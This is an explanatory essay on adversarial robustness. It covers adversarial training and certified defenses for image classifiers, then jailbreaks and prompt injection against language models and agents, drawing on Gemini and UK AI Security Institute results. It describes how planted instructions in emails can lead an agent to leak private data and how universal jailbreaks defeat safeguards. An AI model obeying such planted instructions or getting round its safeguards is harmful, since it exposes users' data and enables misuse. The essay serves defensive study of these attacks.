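Designers can build a defense that defeats a standard test and nothing else. Tramèr and colleagues insisted that no automatic tool could replace adaptive attacks, and noted that AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two defenses that they had broken completely. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from custom attacks. A method called MeanSparse scored 75.28 percent against AutoAttack, which would have been the record, but a custom attack cut its score to 73.10 percent, and RobustBench lists it second.

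Designers have kept making basic mistakes despite these tools. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini played a recording of an attack on a defense that had appeared at IEEE S&P earlier that year, probably the same one whose evaluation code Carlini corrected in the 2024 paper on that conference. The protected model classified 92 percent of ordinary images correctly. When Carlini ran the designers' own attack on a sample of images, accuracy rose to 100 percent. An attack that raises accuracy is presumably going in the wrong direction, so Carlini reversed it by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5 percent.

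### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the one approach that survived every round. The version that Aleksander Mądry and colleagues presented at ICLR 2018 chooses the classifier's weights θ to solve

`min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]`

The inner part finds the change δ, within the limit ε, that most increases the model's loss on each training image *x* with label *y*. The outer part chooses weights that minimize the average of these worst-case losses. In practice, a program attacks each training image with PGD, adjusts the weights so that the model does better on the altered image, and repeats this with the new weights.

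The method leaves the gradient intact, so the resulting model is easy to test. PGD succeeds on many images, and the designers had run all the checks for obfuscated gradients. This is good evidence but not a proof, whereas certified methods such as randomized smoothing provide guarantees.

Adversarial training is slow because every training step includes an attack. With a seven-step attack, each training step computes eight gradients instead of the one that ordinary training needs. The protection is also narrow. Athalye and colleagues noted that a model trained against small changes to every pixel gains only limited robustness to changes measured in another way, such as large changes to a few pixels.

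Adversarially trained models also make more mistakes on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with undefended ones. Where an undefended model with exactly the same architecture was available, the defended models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the images and the type of limit on the attacker's changes.

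Progress on robust accuracy has slowed since 2020. These are the best CIFAR-10 results on RobustBench at various dates:

| Date of publication | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Spring 2018 | 44.04% |
| December 2019 | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | 66.56% |
| November 2023 | 71.07% |
| July 2024 | 73.71% |

The record rose by 22 points in the two and a half years to October 2020 and by only 8 in the nearly four years after that. The 2024 model was still first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). It classifies 93.68 percent of ordinary images correctly, and its designers trained it on 300 million synthetic images, 5,000 times as many as CIFAR-10 contains. Carlini said in the talk that the trend up to 2020 had pointed to roughly 90 percent by then.

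### What the field gained from the breaks

The breaks stopped people from relying on false results. Someone choosing a defense by published figures in early 2018 would have picked thermometer encoding with adversarial training, at 80 percent accuracy under attack, over adversarial training alone, at 47 percent. The combination scored only 30 percent against a stronger attack, so the more complicated defense was also the weaker one. Researchers might also have spent years refining it. Reading the papers more carefully would not have revealed the problem, because the reported tests were genuine and the attacks in them had failed.

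The breaks also produced a usable standard of evidence. Each one showed why an earlier test had been misleading, and AutoAttack implemented many of those lessons in software. Carlini estimated that it now takes two days to tell whether a defense for image classifiers works. But the standard spread slowly. All thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues chose had passed peer review after, or shortly before, the 2017 break of the ten detectors or the 2018 break of the seven defenses.

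It is less clear that any of this made deployed systems safer. Tramèr and colleagues did not believe that any deployed system relied on the thirteen defenses. If they were right, breaking the defenses neither endangered nor protected users. In the cryptography contests, by contrast, the designs that survived went into general use.

Critics argue that the field studied a constraint few real attackers face. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) accepted that researchers may study hypothetical threats, but asked those who present a set of rules as a security problem to give at least one convincing example of where it applies. The limit of 8/255 per pixel is hard to justify this way. Someone trying to get a banned photograph past a website's filter can crop it, add a border, cover part of it or use a different photograph. They have no reason to keep every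 pixel almost unchanged, and a defense that works only within the limit may not stop them.

The threat model also assumes a knowledgeable attacker. Kerckhoffs's principle allows a secret key, and a company could similarly keep its model's weights secret, but RobustBench assumes the attacker has them. This is reasonable because secret weights may protect very little. When Carlini and Wagner attacked one of the ten detectors without access to its weights, they trained their own copy on separate data and made adversarial images that fooled the copy. Those images fooled the original 98 percent of the time.

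RobustBench defends its choice of problem partly on scientific grounds, listing other uses for models that resist small pixel changes, such as making a network's decisions easier to interpret and adapting it to new tasks. Carlini conceded that an image of a cat that a classifier labels as guacamole is "not a real threat", but thought it pointed to a fundamental weakness in all machine learning models. A precise limit on pixel changes also makes results comparable, which let researchers see that progress had slowed. These are good reasons to study the problem, but they don't show that solving it would stop many attacks.

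The slow progress is weak evidence that attack research crowded out defense, because many people were working on defenses. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table alone lists 98 defended models, and Carlini put the number of papers on adversarial examples at more than 9,000. Carlini suggested that the problem may have been too hard, since the attacker sees the whole model and can alter any pixel. If so, the stronger complaint is that researchers on both attack and defense spent years on a very difficult problem that was very different from the attacks most systems face.

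Practitioners had trouble using even the defenses that worked. Bunzel complains that papers rarely compare a robust model with a good ordinary one, so a company can't see how much accuracy it would lose by adopting the robust model. The result depends heavily on which ordinary model is used. RobustBench's own undefended model gets 94.78 percent of ordinary images right and none of the attacked ones. The record holder makes fewer mistakes overall than that model if more than about 1.5 percent of incoming images are adversarial. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's data is 99.5 percent accurate. If attacks also reduce its accuracy to zero, the record holder makes fewer mistakes only when more than about 7 percent of images are adversarial.

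A company might accept a lower threshold if mistakes on attacked images are especially expensive. If each one costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls from 7 percent to about 0.8 percent. Even then, one image in 125 would have to come from someone who had computed a gradient, or copied the work of someone who had, and kept the change to every pixel within the limit.

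## Certified robustness: guarantees too weak for use

A proof that a defense withstands every attack would end the cycle of proposing and breaking image defenses. Researchers can now produce such proofs, called certificates, for neural networks. For large image classifiers, though, the certificates cover only very small changes to an image, and classifiers with certificates make more mistakes on ordinary photographs.

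Attacks that broke heuristic defenses were an explicit reason for research on certified robustness. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) cited the attacks by Carlini, Wagner and Athalye and described formal guarantees as an attempt to escape a "cat-and-mouse game". In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) still gave the unreliability of heuristic defenses as the reason to want proofs.

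### What a certificate proves

Each certificate covers one image and guarantees that no change within a radius *r* will alter the model's answer. The usual limit of 8/255 applies to each color value separately, but many certificates instead limit the *length* of the whole change. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker changes three values by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, the largest change is 0.2 and the length is 0.3.

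The standard score is *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius. Better attacks can lower a model's measured robust accuracy but not its certified accuracy. Certification methods are conservative, so they sometimes fail to certify an image even though no adversarial example exists near it.

### Interval bounds on two neurons

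*Interval bound propagation* is the simplest way to produce a certificate. A program works out the range of values that each input can take, then the range of each neuron's output, and so on to the end of the network. Consider a tiny classifier with two inputs and two neurons, which answers "cat" if its score is above zero:

`a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)`
`b = max(0, x₁ + x₂)`
`score = a − b + 0.9`

For an image with *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.3, the first neuron outputs 0.3, the second outputs 0.9, and the score is 0.3. The ranges depend on how much the attacker may change each input:

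| | Changes up to 0.05 | Changes up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| *x*₂ | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| *a* | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| *b* | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| Score | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.7 |

With the smaller limit, the score stays above zero, so the program can certify the image. With the larger one, the program calculates a lowest possible score of −0.1, so it can't. The image is still safe at that limit, because the two *x*₁ terms cancel and leave a score of 0.9 − 2*x*₂, which never falls below 0.1. The program misses the cancellation because it combines the lowest *a*, which requires *x*₁ to be 0.5, with the highest *b*, which requires *x*₁ to be 0.7. The classifier withstands any change below 0.15, but interval bounds can certify it only up to 0.075.

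These errors build up from layer to layer. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness by Linyi Li, Tao Xie and Bo Li, explains that interval bounds take about as much computation as running the network a few times, but are too loose to certify anything useful on large photographs. Tighter versions of the method track some of the relationships between neurons, but even those fail on ordinary networks with more than about ten layers.

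Exact methods avoid the looseness by considering each neuron's on and off cases separately. Each neuron can double the number of cases, so 50 neurons give up to 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly. Good software skips most of the cases. According to Li and colleagues, it can handle about 10,000 neurons in an ordinary network and about 100,000 in one trained to be easy to verify.

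Training for verifiability also helps interval bounds. The survey's leaderboard, which runs to August 2022, lists certified accuracies above 93 percent on handwritten digits against an attacker who may change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A limit of 0.5 would let the attacker turn any digit into a uniform gray square. But on the color photographs of CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy at the usual limit of 8/255 was 40.06 percent, while the best heuristic defenses of the time scored more than 65 percent under strong attacks.

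### Randomized smoothing

Interval bounds require knowledge of every weight in the network. *Randomized smoothing* requires only the classifier's answers. A program adds random noise to the image many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Other researchers had already proposed the method with looser guarantees when Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer cannot change within the radius

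*r* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The classifier gives the most common answer with probability at least *p*_A, and any other answer with probability at most *p*_B. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose σ is 0.5, *p*_A is 0.99 and *p*_B is 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so *r* is (0.5 / 2) × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16.

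The proof relies on the overlap between noisy copies of an image and noisy copies of a slightly altered version, which keeps the classifier's answers to the two sets from differing much on average. If an attacker makes a change of length *d*, the probability of the original answer falls at worst to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − *d*/σ), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a probability. In the example, a change of length 0.5 could lower that probability from 99 percent to 91 percent, but no further. At a length of 1.16, it could fall to 50 percent, and another answer could win.

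The program estimates these probabilities by sampling because it cannot compute them exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1 percent chance that a certificate would overstate the radius. The number of samples also limits the radius, which is at most about 3.8σ even if the classifier gives the same answer for all 100,000 copies.

### How small the radius is

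Classifiers usually receive photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 color values each. An attacker who changes every value by 8/255, which a person would barely notice, makes a change of length 8/255 × √150,528, or about 12.2, more than ten times the radius in the example.

More noise would extend the radius, but certifying a length of 12.2 with 100,000 samples would require a σ of at least 3.2. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, noise that strong would obscure any picture. A change of length 1.16 spread evenly over the whole photograph alters each value by 0.003. That is about three-quarters of one step on the scale from 0 to 255, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record.

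A limit on length does allow larger changes in a few places. Cohen and colleagues point out that a change of length 1.0 could alter one value by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 values by 8, but 1,000 values are less than 1 percent of the photograph. A ten-by-ten-pixel sticker that shifts each color value by half the scale makes a change of length 8.7, which is also far outside the guarantee.

The difficulty is partly mathematical. Converting a limit on length into a limit on each value means dividing it by 388, the square root of the number of values in each of these photographs. Li and colleagues cite proofs that methods relying only on the class probabilities can't do much better when the input has many dimensions. The best ImageNet result they list for a per-value limit is a certified accuracy of 38.2 percent at 1/255, the smallest change an image file can record.

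### Results on ImageNet

In 2019, smoothing was the only method that could certify anything on full-size ImageNet photographs. Three lines of work have since improved on or offered alternatives to those results:

| Method | Radius (length) | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2019 | 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | 3.0 | 12% | 44% |
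| Smoothing with a denoiser, 2022 | 0.5 | 64.4% | 74.4% |
| Smoothing with a denoiser, 2022 | 1.0 | 52.4% | 74.4% |
| Dual smoothing, 2025 | 1.0 | 48.0% | 74.0% |
| Dual smoothing, 2025 | 2.0 | 17.0% | 74.0% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% |

The largest improvement came from removing most of the noise before classification. Carlini and others did this in 2022 with a diffusion model, a network that generates images from noise. The classifier then receives something close to a normal photograph. The proof still applies because the denoiser counts as part of the classifier.

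Sun and colleagues addressed a different weakness, which is that the noise needed to certify large radii lowers accuracy. The 2022 method certifies nothing at radius 2.0 when σ is 0.5. In dual smoothing, one smoothed model chooses a noise level for each image and a second classifies the image. The final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii, because an attacker who changed the chosen noise level could also change the answer. Dual smoothing certifies more images at radius 2.0, but its results at 0.5 and 1.0 are about four percentage points lower than with fixed noise. Neither result at 2.0 suggests rapid progress, since the survey had already listed 30.4 percent at that radius in 2022.

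*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) requires no noise. It presents a network whose output can never change by more than the length of the change to its input. The layers are built mainly from operations that rotate or shift the data without stretching it. If the cat score is 0.3, no change shorter than 0.3 can bring it to zero, so the score is itself the certified radius. If each of ten layers in an ordinary network might double a change, the only safe assumption is that the whole network multiplies it by 1,024, and a score of 0.3 then certifies a radius of only about 0.0003.

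This restriction makes it hard for the network to learn. The version certified at radius 1.0 has two billion parameters but classifies only 41 percent of ordinary images correctly. That was still a large advance over an earlier network of the same type, which scored 18.8 percent on ordinary images and had a certified accuracy of 14.2 percent. Hu and colleagues also found that accuracy kept rising as they made the network bigger.

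The methods need a lot of computation, either to certify each image or to train the model. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Returning an answer without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the program then declined to answer for 12 percent of images, and an attacker could raise that rate. On CIFAR-10's much smaller photographs, Sun and colleagues measured 14 seconds per image for standard smoothing and 23 for dual smoothing, using 10,000 noisy copies of each and a single graphics card. LipNeXt needs no repeated sampling, but training its largest version takes about 18 minutes for each pass through ImageNet on a machine with eight high-end H100 processors.

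The results in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) look far better than all of these. It reports certified accuracy of up to 81 percent on CIFAR-10 at a radius where earlier smoothing methods reached 29.2 percent, and nearly tenfold faster certification. That radius is the sum of the changes to all values, so the figures don't belong in the table. The method also calculates the effect of noise on a simplified, locally linear version of the model, so its figures are comparable with the others only if the proof also covers the original model. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reported that conventional smoothing could still certify only against small attacks and made models less accurate on legitimate images.

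### Certificates for attacked images

Certificates with a larger radius would still face other objections. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security".

Their main point is that a certificate applies to whatever image the system receives, even if an attacker has already altered it. Suppose someone alters a photograph of a truck so heavily that the model classifies it as a cat with high confidence. The system may then certify "cat" at radius 0.5. The certificate is mathematically correct, since no image within 0.5 of the altered one gets a different answer, but the answer is wrong. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) had demonstrated this with real classifiers, using large changes to produce wrong answers with "spoofed" certificates.

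Cullen and colleagues also describe a classifier that ignores its input and gives one particular answer with a probability of 75 percent. With σ at 0.5, every image would receive a certificate of radius 0.34. Published accuracy figures don't have this problem, because researchers know the right answers for their test sets and count only the images classified correctly. A company running a classifier usually can't do this, because it doesn't know the right answers.

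Still, a certificate can be useful if the company has good reason to believe that attackers are limited to changes smaller than *r*. In that case the original photograph lies within *r* of the one the company received, so the model would have given the original the same answer, and any attack made no difference. But few attackers have to respect such a limit, and the one in the truck example made a bigger change.

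Certificates also cover only the kind of change the proof assumes. Turning a photograph by a few degrees changes most of its pixel values, so a certificate for small pixel changes does not cover rotation. An attacker who learns which kind of change a system certifies can use a different kind.

Cullen and colleagues' last objection is that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who knows that an image has a certified radius of 0.5 can skip searching within that distance and waste fewer attempts. The researchers recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This advice is sensible but gives limited protection, because an attacker who has the model can calculate the certificates, and the usual threat model for image classifiers assumes that the attacker has it.

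They considered the argument that a partial guarantee is better than none, and answered that the word "guarantee" will lead people to neglect other protections. They support this prediction mainly by comparison with differential privacy, where a mathematical promise can be used as advertising. The prediction seems plausible for buyers who never read the conditions, but it is a weaker objection to certificates used by engineers who know exactly which property they need.

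### Proofs about a different network

Even a suitable certificate may not apply to the program a company runs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) attributes this problem to computer arithmetic. Verification software analyzes a network that calculates with exact numbers, but real computers round. In one common number format, with rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it subtracts first and then adds 1. Graphics processors do many additions at once and may change their order from one run to the next.

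Szász and colleagues used this difference to build networks with hidden switches. Such a network behaves well in exact arithmetic and passes verification, but misbehaves on a computer that adds in a particular order or with a particular precision. Every verifier they tested wrongly passed these networks. The attack requires someone to design the network maliciously, so it matters most to a buyer who relies on a supplier's certificate. One possible remedy is to run networks in fixed-point arithmetic, where verifiers can firmly bound the rounding error.

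Neither this attack nor the spoofed certificates disproved a theorem for the changes that the theorem covered. Supporters of certification can fairly say that it ended the cycle of broken defenses for those changes. The 37 percent that Cohen and colleagues certified in 2019 remains valid, apart from a small allowance for sampling error, and later work has built on the same theorem.

### Small networks in aircraft

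Supporters also argue that certificates suit narrow systems better than they suit photographs. Li and colleagues name aircraft control as an area where exact verification is already feasible. The best-known example is a neural network for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) recounts that researchers proved exact safety properties of the network.

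A system like ACAS Xu avoids most of the problems with photographs. The part that recommends turns uses seven quantities, including the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and both speeds. Engineers can specify the right advice for whole ranges of these quantities, so a proof can cover the situations that matter instead of a tiny region around one input. The network can also be small enough for exact verification methods.

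But ACAS X, the collision avoidance system that regulators accepted, does not rely on a neural network. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), it stores a score for each possible maneuver in a large numeric table and picks the maneuver with the best score. Researchers have explored using neural networks to compress the table, which must fit in the aircraft's computer. The famous proof therefore concerns a possible replacement for the table.

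Aviation also has a protection that is useful but imperfect. TCAS, the older system that ACAS X is designed to replace, follows hand-written rules. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that it reduces the risk of a midair collision by a factor of about 62 if both aircraft have it and their pilots follow its advice. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one followed air traffic control instead of TCAS. Regulators continued to require TCAS, and engineers later designed ACAS X, which handles uncertainty better. However, other aircraft are not trying to cause a collision, so an average reduction in risk means more here than it would against an attacker who looks for the worst case.

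Industry is still interested in proofs about neural networks. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace studied how formal methods could help approve machine learning for aircraft, and concluded that the tools needed further development before they could handle larger models (*IPC Project ForMuLA*). A researcher at Airbus gave a tutorial on verifying networks that estimate how far an aircraft needs to brake (*(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*). Neither source describes a certified network in service, though companies may use such networks without publicizing them. Cullen and colleagues also judged that certification research remained at a low level of readiness for practical use.

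Lack of access is another obstacle. *Bounding the Black Box* notes that exact verification requires a model's complete design and weights, which companies that sell AI systems rarely disclose. Outside regulators and customers therefore often can't verify a network, though its manufacturer can. Smoothing needs only the model's answers, but whoever runs the model must add the noise and collect thousands of answers for each input.

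### Did the demand for proof mislead the field?

Some evidence suggests that breakers' standards pushed researchers toward claims that are provable but unhelpful. A designer who published a heuristic defense in 2018 risked a public refutation within months, while publishing a theorem carried little such risk. The mathematics then influenced which attacks the theorems covered. Cohen and colleagues showed that if one knows only the class probabilities, the changes that Gaussian noise can certify are exactly those up to a certain length. This limit fit the proof, but nobody had found that real attackers limit the length of their changes.

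The demand for proof does not fully explain these artificial limits, because designers of heuristic defenses had adopted similar ones without proving anything. Some researchers have also tried to certify robustness to more realistic changes. Li and colleagues list work on rotated images, patches with content chosen by the attacker, replaced words and tampered training data. Rotation is comparatively easy because a single number, the angle, describes the change. A program can divide the range of angles into tiny intervals and bound the effect within each.

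In 2022, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 25 percentage points lower than the best accuracy under strong attacks. A better attack could still lower the second figure. But new attacks since 2018 have lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained models by only a few points, so a company that needed this kind of protection would probably have been better off with one of those models, even without a proof. A reviewer who accepted only proofs would have pushed the company toward the weaker, certified model. The field as a whole avoided this mistake, and researchers kept improving adversarial training alongside certificates.

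A demand for proof can also lead to practical tools, such as Rust. Its compiler rejects some safe programs, just as interval bounds fail to certify some safe images. A programmer can usually rewrite a rejected program so that it does the same job, but changing a classifier until it passes usually makes it recognize fewer photographs. Certified robustness is therefore less practical more because of this lost accuracy than because it requires a proof.

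Cullen and colleagues put more of the blame on ordinary publishing habits. Researchers compete for higher scores on the same few image collections and seldom report what practitioners need to know, such as how much memory and time each method takes on the same task. An annual competition makes such comparisons for one family of methods. In 2025 it ran tools from eight teams on 25 sets of problems, using computers of equal cost, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Cullen and colleagues note that the competition has covered methods related to interval bounds but not smoothing, so a company choosing between the two would have to run its own comparison.

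## Defenses for language models and agents

Research on image classifiers had a fixed limit on the attacker and a clear test of success. Research on language models has neither, and published defenses for them have failed in much the same way as those for image classifiers. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had defeated twelve published defenses, most of which had shown near-zero attack success in their original evaluations. Companies have still made some attacks take much more work. Some researchers also no longer rely on the model to resist every attack, and instead limit what it can do when an attack succeeds.

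### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to answer such a request anyway. The attacker is the person using the model.

In a *prompt injection*, someone attacks a model's user by planting instructions in text that the model will read while working for that user, such as an email or a web page. The danger is greatest with *agents*, which are language models that can use tools, for example to search an inbox or make a payment. If an email contains planted instructions, an agent asked to summarize the user's inbox might also forward private messages to a stranger.

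Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", explained in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it comes from SQL injection, the attack on the online shop's login form. The patched form keeps what a customer types separate from the command, but a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one stream of text. Nobody knows how to make it reliably obey the request while treating the email only as information.

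### Harder to define, solve and measure

Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many of the image defenses, wrote *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2026) with Javier Rando and Jie Zhang. They point out that researchers never solved even the problem of small pixel changes. The field has now moved on to problems the four consider harder to define, solve and evaluate.

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it changes the label while keeping the change to the image within a set limit. For a jailbreak, someone has to decide whether the model's answer is harmful, and harm has no formal definition. Early studies searched the answer for certain phrases. Later ones mostly used another language model as the judge, but these judges make mistakes and attackers can fool them. A defense that filters answers with a model similar to the judge may get a near-perfect score because both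 models miss the same harmful answers. People also struggle to judge answers, since a non-expert can't tell whether dangerous-looking instructions would work.

There is also no natural limit on what an attacker of a language model may do. In work on image classifiers, researchers restricted pixel changes because turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack. A language model should never produce forbidden content, so any input that elicits it counts as a successful attack. In some studies, the attacker may even retrain the model.

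Other goals have also become vaguer. *Machine unlearning* originally meant removing the influence of one training example, and exact methods for this exist. Researchers now want a model to forget a whole subject, such as bioweapons, while remaining good at biology, but the boundary between the two subjects is unclear.

Strong attacks are harder to find for text than for images because text does not vary continuously. An attacker can follow the gradient by changing a pixel value slightly, but cannot move partway from one word to another. The search space is also large, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token texts. According to Rando and colleagues, automated searches do worse than human experts. A defense that survives an automated attack has therefore passed only a weak test, and its designer has no reliable way to generate the strongest attacks for training.

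Results are also difficult to reproduce. Companies update their models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats an experiment may be testing a different system. The side effects of a defense are also hard to measure. A defense that makes a model refuse every request would keep it safe but make it useless. No single set of questions can show that a defended model still performs well on everything else people use it for.

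These complaints apply more to jailbreaks than to prompt injections. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear, because anyone can check whether, for example, the agent sent an email. They still find the attacks hard to limit and to search for, and realistic test environments take a lot of work to build.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached similar conclusions in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They add that one check on tests of image defenses doesn't work for language models. If an attack on an image defense fails even without limits, that suggests the test is faulty. But automated attacks on language models often fail even when nothing limits them and the model has no defense.

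Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to work on smaller, measurable questions. Benchmarks, for instance, should score each kind of harm separately. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it, so a combined score doesn't distinguish weak protection from a developer's choice. Schwinn and colleagues also recommend testing open models that anyone can download and setting up shared leaderboards like the one for image classifiers.

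Rando and colleagues similarly suggest that a paper should state whether it aims to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding. For papers that aim to advance understanding, they favor narrow, formal problems, such as image attacks with a limit on pixel changes. This would make results comparable, but a formal problem used in place of jailbreaks could be as far from real attacks as the pixel limit was.

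### Objections to the pessimism

One objection Rando and colleagues discuss is that the field looks less successful because it has finally taken on real security problems. People do try to misuse chatbots, which is a good reason to study jailbreaks, but that doesn't make it easier to tell whether a defense against them works.

Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images. An image classifier must apply the label "guacamole" to pictures of guacamole but not to pictures of cats, while a chatbot can refuse to give instructions for explosives in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, so it is still hard to define what the model must never write and to check that it never does.

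Companies may also not need a model that resists every attack, because they can add other safeguards. Rando and colleagues accept that this has protected users, but object that the combined systems are complicated and partly secret, which prevents outsiders from testing them rigorously. Kerckhoffs's principle supports this objection.

The last objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues think this may be true of typical attacks, but they think resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved. The best data on this come from Google and the UK government.

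### Google's tests of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's work on prompt injection. In the main tests, a Gemini model acted as an assistant with access to invented private data, such as a passport number. An attacker who could not see the data planted a message meant to make the model send the data to the attacker. Against Gemini 2.0 without added defenses, at least one of three automated attacks succeeded in more than 70 percent of cases in every setting. Producing a highly effective message cost less than $10.

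The team then tested eight defenses against three attacks each, comparing a version of the attack adapted to the defense with one designed for the undefended model. The adapted version did at least as well in 16 of the 24 combinations. It did worse in the other eight, where the researchers suspected something like the obfuscated gradients of earlier image defenses.

For Gemini 2.5, they used a version of adversarial training. They generated thousands of successful attacks in varied conversations, then trained the model to ignore the planted instructions and finish the user's task. The table gives the success rate of the attacks. The two rows for new attacks without a warning show the most successful attack on each model:

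| Test | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,799 prompts with attacks designed for Gemini 2.0 | 92% | 18% |
| New attacks, email tool | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| New attacks, calendar tool | 100% | 94.6% |
| New attacks, calendar tool, with a warning added | 10.8% | 6.2% |

The old attacks made the new model look much safer than it was, and Shi and colleagues write that they would have drawn the wrong conclusion without adaptive tests. The training examples included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain why the strongest attack still succeeded so often with the calendar tool. The other two attacks became much less successful with that tool. Across all three attacks and both tools, the success rate fell by an average of 47 percentage points.

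According to the report, the training did not noticeably harm the model's general abilities. The trained model matched other leading models on a public ranking, although this is weaker evidence than a comparison with an otherwise identical model that lacked the training. If the finding is right, adversarial training reduces general performance far less here than in image classifiers.

The warning in the last row is a reminder, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal the user's private information. It helped more than the training did, but it could interfere when a user really wants to share something private. Gemini products have further protections that were not part of these tests.

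Whether 6.2 percent is a good result depends on how easily an attacker can try again. If the rate held outside the laboratory, someone who sent the message to 1,000 users would obtain about 62 passport numbers, compared with 946 without the warning. Willison criticizes defenses of this kind, writing that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because attackers will look for the remaining 1 percent. Google's researchers consider guarantees unattainable for large models and aim to make attacks harder and more expensive. Seven of the report's 14 authors also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, so they knew how such defenses fail.

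### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how hard AI systems are to attack by timing its experts as they try to jailbreak them. In December 2025 its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. For the older one, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that worked on a wide range of requests about biological misuse. The newer one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

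The institute found such a *universal jailbreak* for every system it tested, so a count of breaks alone would not distinguish these two systems. But the difference between 10 minutes and seven hours matters to a company or government worried about misuse, especially since the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts.

The institute attributes the improvement to layers of protection. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, run separate classifiers that monitor conversations for harmful content, and look for universal jailbreaks so they can fix them quickly. The institute also mentions bounties for outsiders who get past the safeguards, like the bug bounties for ordinary software. An unclaimed bounty, like an unbroken cipher, is encouraging only if capable people have tried.

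Defenses for language models have improved unevenly. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk summarized by the research organization FAR.AI, Xander Davies (2025) reported that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Models with publicly available weights were about 15 times easier to attack than closed ones. Anyone who downloads such a model can disable its safeguards, and the developer can't repair the copy.

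These figures support the claim that newer models are harder to attack, but only for models whose developers have invested in protection. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097). Google's researchers found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, because they also follow planted instructions better.

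Expert time is a useful measure, but two systems don't establish a trend, and the result depends on who does the testing. It also measures the effort needed to find a jailbreak, which is greater than the effort needed to use a published one. A safeguard that takes seven hours to break may therefore protect a system for a long time or hardly at all, depending on how quickly the developer notices and fixes a jailbreak that spreads. The institute presents safeguards as a way to delay misuse while society prepares, and does not expect them to prevent all of it.

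### CaMeL's separation of instructions and data

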